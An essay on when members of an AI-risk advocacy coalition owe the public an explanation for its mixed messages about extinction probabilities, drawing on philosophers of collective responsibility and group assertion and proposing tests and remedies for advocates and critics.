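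Inconsistency between advocates' words and actions may do more damage than conflicting probabilities. A 1997 study of Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, found that the group limited its wider support by professing nonviolence while using tactics that conflicted with it. Critics see a similar conflict in AI companies that warn their technology could kill everyone while racing to build it. Axios thought the question on people's minds in September was why we are racing toward a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us. Even if every researcher in the industry agreed on a 10% risk, the public would still want an answer to that question.

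### When experts disagree in public

How much people trust an expert who disagrees with another depends heavily on the expert's field and vested interests. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* describes an experiment in which participants rated a person who disputed a scientist's claim. Trust was 0.40 standard deviations lower if the person had a vested interest, and 0.93 lower if the person's expertise was in an unrelated field. Participants who were better at scientific reasoning reacted more strongly to both.

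These comparisons are between different kinds of dissenter, so they don't measure how disagreement itself affects trust. They do suggest that questioning Hubinger's expertise was an effective line of attack for Gold. The result for vested interests is harder to apply, because some people thought Hubinger's warning was marketing for Anthropic, while others will have believed him more readily because he was warning about his own employer's product. Disarmament campaigners relied on the second reaction when they recruited former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll, to speak at rallies.

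Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people conflicting probabilities of AI catastrophe and measures what they then believe. Soares's Harvard discussion with Kestin comes closest. Kestin and Soares report that 60% of the attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates and that none lowered them. But no comparison group heard only one speaker, so we can't tell whether the conversation made Soares's case more or less persuasive.

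Disagreement could both help and hurt a coalition. A listener might find the moderate more reasonable beside the pessimist, but also decide that people who disagree this much can't know what they are talking about. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics increased support for moderate groups without reducing support for the broader cause, such as climate policy. But a person who already accepts that the climate is warming doesn't need activists to agree before supporting a policy. Most people have no similar independent reason to believe anything about superintelligence, so disagreement among the experts could hurt advocates more on AI than on climate.

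Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning participants to four groups. The first would read a warning from a named expert who puts the risk at 10%, and the second a warning from one who puts it at 95%. The third would read both, with each number attributed to its speaker, and the fourth would read a news report that merged them into "experts say AI could kill everyone". All four groups would then estimate the risk themselves and rate their trust in AI researchers in general, and the first and third would also rate their trust in the moderate expert. If the third group trusted that expert more than the first group did, the contrast would have helped the moderate. If it trusted researchers in general less than both of the first two groups did, the field would have lost credibility. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show the effect of merging the warnings. With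 800 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

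## When members of a coalition answer for its mixed message

Readers of the September 2026 coverage could easily have thought that several researchers had issued a single warning. Journalists caused much of this confusion, but advocates can cause it too, for instance by repeating an ally's slogan without saying they disagree with it. The firm that sold loft insulation through two salesmen is a counterexample to the last premise of the different-people reply, that nobody has anything to answer for as long as different people sincerely say different things. But a movement is much looser than a firm, so we need to know which of its members, if any, owe the public an explanation.

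A person can owe an explanation without being guilty. Hannah Arendt argued in *Collective Responsibility* (1987) that we can be liable for things we have not done, but guilty only of things we actively took part in. She was replying to the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A law journal in Kazakhstan has republished his 1968 paper on the subject in Russian as *Коллективная ответственность* (2025).

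Feinberg says that a person is ordinarily liable for a harm only if she contributed to it, was at fault, and her fault caused the harm. The law sometimes relaxes these conditions. If a careless employee injures somebody, the employer may have to pay even if he chose and supervised the employee properly. He becomes liable for the carelessness without being guilty of it. Similarly, a moderate advocate might owe the public a correction without having lied to anyone.

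### The group and its members

The philosopher Peter French distinguishes *aggregates*, such as the crowd at a car accident, from *conglomerates*, such as companies and universities. A conglomerate has procedures for making decisions and keeps its identity as its members come and go. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, blame for harm done by an aggregate belongs to the individuals in it, whereas a conglomerate can be to blame as a body. But French warns, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), that blaming the body doesn't establish whether any particular member is to blame. Some members may well deserve blame, but a critic has to show that separately.

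Feinberg gives an example in which no member is at fault. A philosophy department lets a student continue after two of its members volunteer to supervise his dissertation. A year later one of them has left and the other has died, nobody else wants the job, and the department breaks its promise. None of the remaining members promised the student anything. But if somebody made the department keep its promise, one of them would have to supervise him.

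In a 2011 book discussed in the same Stanford article, List and Pettit argue that a group can be blameworthy if it faces a serious moral choice, knows that what it is doing is wrong and controls its actions. The article's author objects that they never explain what a group's control consists of, and that they argue only that the problem is no worse for groups than for individuals. Even so, a nonprofit whose board approves everything it publishes has about as much control over its message as any group could.

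Such a group usually speaks through somebody. Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, argues that a speaker's statement counts as the group's if she has the authority to speak for it, even if no member asserts the same thing. She imagines a police chief in a sexist town who has the sole power to appoint a spokesperson and chooses a woman, Jane. The townspeople ignore Jane and the other officers resent her, but her statements are still the department's. So an organisation can't disown its press officer's estimate just because nobody else on the staff believes it.

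Garcia-Godinez (2026) argues in *Proxy Responsibility* that who must repair the damage from such a statement depends on whether the spokesperson stayed within the authority the organisation gave her. If she did, the organisation is the author of the statement and must repair the damage. If she didn't, she is the author, although the organisation may still be liable for failing to supervise her. He treats blame separately, and holds that both parties normally have to account for what they did together because both took part intentionally.

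It is harder to hold an unorganised group responsible. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even strangers can be responsible as a group for failing to organise themselves. In one of her examples, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg. He needs a tourniquet, but they can't agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article objects that the situation called for one sensible person to act, and that the blame falls on the three individually.

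Whoever is right about the pedestrians, the objection is convincing when applied to people who discuss AI risk online. Each of them can make her own estimate clear without the group organising first, and we can individually criticise those who fail to do so.

### Four conditions for a member's responsibility

McGary (1986), in *Morality and Collective Liability*, asked when people are liable for an unjust practice they did not directly engage in. One of his examples was *blockbusting*, in which an American estate agent sold a house in a white neighbourhood cheaply to a black family, expecting that white families would move out and he could sell their homes at a large profit. McGary held other people liable if they knew or should have known about such a practice, and either identified with those who engaged in it or failed to dissociate themselves from them.

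A confusing message about AI is far less serious than racial oppression, but his approach can be adapted to it. A member of a coalition has little excuse if she knows that audiences have the wrong idea, contributed to the message that misled them, benefits from their confusion and could easily correct it. Many members will meet only some of these conditions, so it matters which are necessary.

A member should answer for a misunderstanding only if she knows about it, or would know if she had taken reasonable care. She can't correct a misunderstanding she has never heard of, but if only actual knowledge counted, she could protect herself by never reading the replies to her posts. McGary describes a tour guide who tells his party to drink from a stream without checking it. The guide can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know about the contamination, because checking was part of his job. If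 he had tested the water and missed a very rare bacterium, he would have an excuse. A press officer should look at how newspapers reported her organisation's statement, whereas a programmer who signed a petition one evening doesn't have to monitor the coverage for years.

Contribution is necessary too, but people disagree about what counts as contributing. One signature among the 134,015 on the Superintelligence Statement makes no detectable difference to what the public believes, so every signatory could deny having contributed. The philosopher Christopher Kutz would reject this excuse. As Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz holds that somebody who intentionally takes part in a harm is accountable for what the group does together, whatever difference she made herself. Levine gives the example of an airman in the bombing of Dresden, who might say that he doesn't care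 about the 35,000 dead because his own plane did not affect the number. Levine thinks we should regard that attitude as a moral defect.

In *Epistemic Complicity*, Boult does require a causal contribution. He argues that people who have done little or nothing wrong in forming their own beliefs can share the blame for someone else's faulty ones. A moderate may have excellent reasons for her 10% estimate and still be complicit if she encourages others to adopt a 95% estimate on poor grounds.

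For a petition with more than a hundred thousand names, Kutz's view is stricter than Boult's. But Kutz's principle applies to people who intentionally participate in a wrong or a harm, and most signatories intend only to support a demand. It seems to count against a signatory mainly if she knows that the petition is misleading people and still helps promote it. The two views will often agree in practice, because a few well-known signatories do most of the persuading and so do make a difference.

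Silence can sometimes contribute too. Feinberg imagines two bank robbers. One friend approves their plan, another lends a gun, a third drives the car and a farmer shelters them all afterwards. Every one of them is guilty of the robbery. The farmer's neighbour finds out, disapproves and does nothing, which is a lesser offence. An old acquaintance sees the robbers entering the bank with suspicious bulges in their pockets but doesn't want to get involved. He has done nothing legally wrong, though Feinberg thinks we can still blame him.

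Nobody has time to correct every exaggeration by every ally, so a moderate's silence should count as contributing to the mixed message only if the audience has good reason to take it for agreement. She should speak up if a colleague sitting next to her on stage says "all of us here think this will probably kill everyone", but she has no duty to if he says it on a podcast she has never heard.

A member of a coalition can be responsible for its mixed message without benefiting from it. A moderate who loses donors because the public mistakes her for an extremist still helps to mislead people if she keeps repeating the extremists' slogans. Benefiting is not enough to make a member responsible either, since a moderate who did nothing to bring about the comparison may still look more reasonable next to someone who is certain of doom.

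Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be responsible for a past wrong just because its present members benefit from it. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article, Linda Radzik thinks it can, while Janna Thompson replies that benefiting from a harm is not the same as causing it. McGary wants people to refuse any further enrichment from an unjust practice. That makes sense for money, but a moderate can't give back a reputation for being moderate. Benefiting does give her a motive, so a critic has reason to look more closely at what she did.

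Ease of correction is the hardest condition to assess, because whether someone needs to meet it depends on what she did. In another of Feinberg's examples, one armed man robs a carriage full of train passengers. They could have overpowered him together, but one or two might have been hurt, and Feinberg doesn't blame any individual for failing to be a hero. An advocate who adds "my own estimate is about 10%" to a post risks no injury, so she can't use the passengers' excuse. Similarly, McGary doesn't require people to travel far or spend more than a modest sum, although he expects more of those with power and influence.

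Having to make a large sacrifice is a poor excuse for somebody who created the false impression on purpose. A campaigner who invented a number owes her listeners the truth even if she loses her job for telling it. Members who merely helped to spread a misleading message have to correct it only as far as they can without much sacrifice.

### Five cases

The conditions give different answers for different members of a coalition. These cases are invented, and the table describes a typical version of each.

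| Case | Knows, or should know | Contributes | Could correct cheaply | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spokesperson picks the number to suit the audience | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | She does, and often her organisation |
| An organisation publishes both framings as its own | Yes | Yes | Yes | The organisation, and the staff responsible |
| A funder supports groups with opposed estimates | Usually | Only by paying | Yes | Nobody, unless the funder arranged the contrast |
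| A moderate repeats a slogan written by people near certainty | Once readers misunderstand it | Yes | Yes | She does |
| Strangers merely agree that the risk is serious | Sometimes | No | Each for herself | Nobody |

Suppose the spokesperson believes the risk is 30%, but tells worried donors 60% and a sceptical parliamentary committee 5%. She has deceived both audiences, whatever theory of groups we accept. Whether her organisation is also responsible depends on what it told her to do. If the board had adopted 30% as its official estimate and instructed her to give that figure, she exceeded her authority, and on Garcia-Godinez's account she is responsible for the false numbers, not the organisation. But the board still has to explain itself if it heard recordings of both meetings and did nothing.

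If the board had asked her to present an estimate without specifying which one, Garcia-Godinez would say that the organisation presented an estimate, but that the particular number may not be its own. The organisation could still bear some responsibility for the result, as an employer does. If the board had told her to say whatever worked, it couldn't claim that she merely exercised authority it had given her, because Garcia-Godinez thinks nobody can authorise what they have no right to do themselves. The board would be to blame for encouraging her to deceive people.

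An organisation that publishes both framings hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, because the two are compatible. But suppose a donor asks for evidence that catastrophe is 60% likely, and the staff send him an article about why a 1% chance would be enough. If every sentence the organisation publishes is true, it has misled him without lying. *Group Assertions and Group Lies* (Marsili, 2023) criticises Lackey's account for failing to distinguish misleading from lying. The distinction affects how harshly we should judge the organisation, but it owes the donor a direct answer either way.

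The editor who approved both articles has to answer for this, but an accountant who has read neither does not. Perhaps the article about the 1% was written in 2019 by people who have since left, and their successors never noticed the tension between it and the new one. In that case, as in Feinberg's philosophy department, someone at the organisation has to fix a problem they didn't cause. An easy fix would be to put both claims on one page and explain which of the organisation's policies depend on the higher number.

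A foundation that funds both groups is unlike the friend who lent the robbers a gun for a robbery, because there is nothing wrong with researching a risk and reporting an honest estimate. If it doesn't know whether 10% or 90% is closer to the truth, it has a good reason to pay for work by people on both sides, much as a research council might support two physicists with rival theories. It would be answerable for the mixed message if it had selected the two groups because they sounded persuasive together, or had told one to approach the public and the other to approach ministers. Otherwise it only needs to be open about its grants and make clear that a grant is not an endorsement. Open Philanthropy went a little further in 2023 when it published the range of its panellists' estimates.

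The most common case is probably a moderate who repeats someone else's slogan. Suppose she puts the risk at 10% and posts the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to an audience of 200,000 people. If one reader in twenty takes this as her own forecast, 10,000 people misunderstand her view. Nobody could reasonably demand that she reply to each of them, which would take over 83 hours at thirty seconds per reply. But she could have added a sentence with her own estimate to the original post in less than a minute, and she can still add one underneath it.

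She may not disagree with the slogan. The book's title is conditional, so if she doubts that anybody will build superintelligence, she can repeat it honestly, but readers won't know this unless she tells them. She also has less to explain if she is recommending the book, as General Shanahan did, and mentions her doubts in the same paragraph. If somebody later quotes the praise without the doubts, that person has more to explain than she does.

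Strangers who happen to agree that AI is dangerous have made no shared statement. Some of them will know that the public is confused, and some may gain from the confusion, but neither means they contributed to it. The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson would add that people are less responsible for a group's actions when they had no choice about joining or leaving. People choose to sign a petition, but a critic can call anybody a "doomer", and a person given that label has no formal way to give it up.

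One thing can turn strangers into something more. Lackey imagines protesters outside a dean's office after the university has fired a professor. On the first day one of them, Mary, tells reporters what "we" object to, and she is only giving her own view of what the group thinks. The protesters keep meeting, she keeps talking to the press, and nobody objects. Eventually, Lackey argues, she does speak for them, because their failure to object has given her the authority. (Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects Lackey's wider theory, which divides group assertions into those that members coordinate and those that spokespeople make.)

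Mary's fellow protesters saw each other regularly and could hear what she was saying. Regular members of a small campaign group are in the same position if one of them keeps telling journalists that "we" expect everyone to die. People who have read a few posts on LessWrong are not, because most of them will never hear what that member told journalists.

### Will a moderate say it in front of allies?

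Critics can't see what a moderate knows or intends, so they need signs harder to fake than another moderate essay. Commenters under *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* proposed some. One expected an honest moderate, when challenged, to admit that others in the group make wilder claims, and to treat those people accordingly instead of ignoring the claims for the sake of solidarity. The commenter was also very suspicious of a reasonable person who gains too much from an unreasonable ally, and compared the pair to a good cop and a bad cop.

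Another commenter, apparently called Viliam, suggested the stricter test of asking the moderate to write on the group's own forum that the bold claim is false. Viliam would become suspicious of somebody who rejected the claim in private but carefully avoided doing so in public, especially if the next day they shared an ally's post making the claim.

The test needs milder wording when applied to AI. Someone who puts the risk at 10% usually thinks that someone who puts it at 95% is overconfident, but may not think the higher estimate absurd. She could pass the test by writing on LessWrong, "I disagree with Yudkowsky about this, and I think the chance is nearer one in ten." The test should also apply to people with high estimates. Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain should be willing to tell his allies that Ord's support for AI safety is not evidence for that estimate.

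Whether a moderate writes the post or refuses would tell a critic far more than another fifty moderate essays. Suppose that 80% of honest moderates would write it, but only 20% of those deliberately providing cover would. The critic who thinks there is a 30% chance that she is providing cover should lower that estimate to about 10% if she writes the post and raise it to about 63% if she refuses.

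But honest people have other reasons to refuse. As one commenter pointed out, if strangers can get information from you by threatening your reputation, you will spend a lot of time answering strangers. If only 40% of honest moderates would write the post on request, a refusal should raise the critic's suspicion only from 30% to about 36%. So a critic should give much more weight to what a moderate has already said in front of allies than to her failure to reply to him.

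A refusal could also be strategic. McGary makes an exception for people who fail to dissociate themselves as part of a reasonable plan to prevent greater harm, such as someone who collaborates with a tyranny in order to destroy it. A moderate might similarly keep quiet in public because she is trying to persuade a pessimistic organisation from within to state its claims more carefully. McGary admits that resistance can be hard to distinguish from mere collaboration. Anyone who relies on this excuse should at least be able to point to something she changed.

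### The case for leaving members alone

Some philosophers would reject the idea of answering for a coalition. In *Collective Responsibility*, H. D. Lewis (1948) thought it especially certain that nobody can be morally responsible for what another person does, and he called collective responsibility barbarous. The conditions above are mostly compatible with this objection, because the moderate answers only for her own post and the board only for its own instructions.

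Lewis's principle does rule out blaming someone merely for being on the same side as Yudkowsky, and there is a practical reason to agree, since nobody controls a movement. Feinberg describes a medieval English system in which every man belonged to a group of neighbours who guaranteed his behaviour. If they failed to produce him to answer a criminal charge, each of them paid a fine. Feinberg thinks this was sensible when there were no professional police and neighbours worked side by side in the fields, where they could keep an eye on each other. But he thinks it unjust to hold a group collectively liable unless its members have the kind of solidarity and control over each other that those villagers had. People who worry about AI have neither, as they are scattered over several continents and many know one another only by username.

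Membership doesn't prove agreement, either. Lackey describes an officer who joins a sexist police department to undermine its policies from the inside. He draws a salary and has the same authority as his colleagues, but he accepts none of those policies. The experts who signed the pause letter without wanting a pause are a milder example.

Holding everyone responsible for everyone else could also leave the public less informed. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article mentions that the US Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for a whole ship over the actions of a few sailors, and that this damages morale and usually doesn't work. Advocates who expected similar treatment would have a strong incentive to make each other agree. If those who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and those who put it at 95% all promised to say 50%, their message would be consistent, but none of them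 would be giving an honest estimate. A minister who heard the agreed figure would not learn that her advisers disagreed about whether catastrophe was likely.

### What critics owe

A critic who accuses a named person of switching should be able to quote two comparable statements by that person. If he has only one, he can still criticise it, but he can't use an ally's words as the other half of the contradiction. Shackel's argument that a doctrine itself can be at fault could support a criticism of the doctrine, but it isn't evidence of what any particular believer has done.

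A critic should also ask before he accuses. One commenter under Sotala's post admitted to sliding between two views without noticing, for example while reading a book about consciousness, and thought that shouting "motte and bailey!" would only put such a person on the defensive. Asking "Do you think this is likely, or only that it's serious enough to act on?" lets an honest advocate clear things up. If she dodges the question, the critic has better evidence than before.

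When someone answers clearly, the critic should accept the answer as her position. Viliam predicted the frustrating reply "good for you" from a critic who still believes that everyone else in the group holds the bold view. One person's denial is little evidence about the others, but the critic has no grounds to include her in the accusation. If dozens of people make the same denial, he should reconsider his view of the group too.

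Critics have a stronger case against organisations. If a nonprofit says on its website that extinction is likely, but its director tells a committee that it takes no position, a critic can ask the nonprofit which statement it stands by without knowing what any employee privately believes.

### What would be enough

An advocate can meet most of her responsibility for a coalition's mixed message in three sentences. She might write: "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. That takes into account that governments may step in, and if they don't, I would say 25%. Some of the people I campaign with think it is much more likely." This states her probability, the event, the deadline and the condition, so a critic can check it against what she says later. It also tells readers that her coalition's slogans may not reflect her own forecast.

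She should include something like this wherever she repeats a slogan that goes beyond her own view. On most other occasions, she could link to a permanent page instead of answering the same question again. If her estimate changes, she can add the new one with its date and leave the old one visible, as Carlsmith did. If a newspaper attributes a colleague's 95% to her, it is reasonable to request a correction once, but she doesn't have to contact every website that copied the story.

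People who have no probability estimate can say so too. A signatory might write that she has no idea how likely extinction is and supports a prohibition because she distrusts the companies. Readers would then know not to attribute an estimate of either 10% or 95% to her.

Organisations need to do a little more, because more people rely on what they publish. If an organisation has an official estimate from its board, its spokespeople should give that estimate to both donors and parliament. If it has none, they should say so and attribute any figure to the person who holds it. The organiser of a joint statement can let signatories add a line about their own views, and should not write a headline that many of them would reject.
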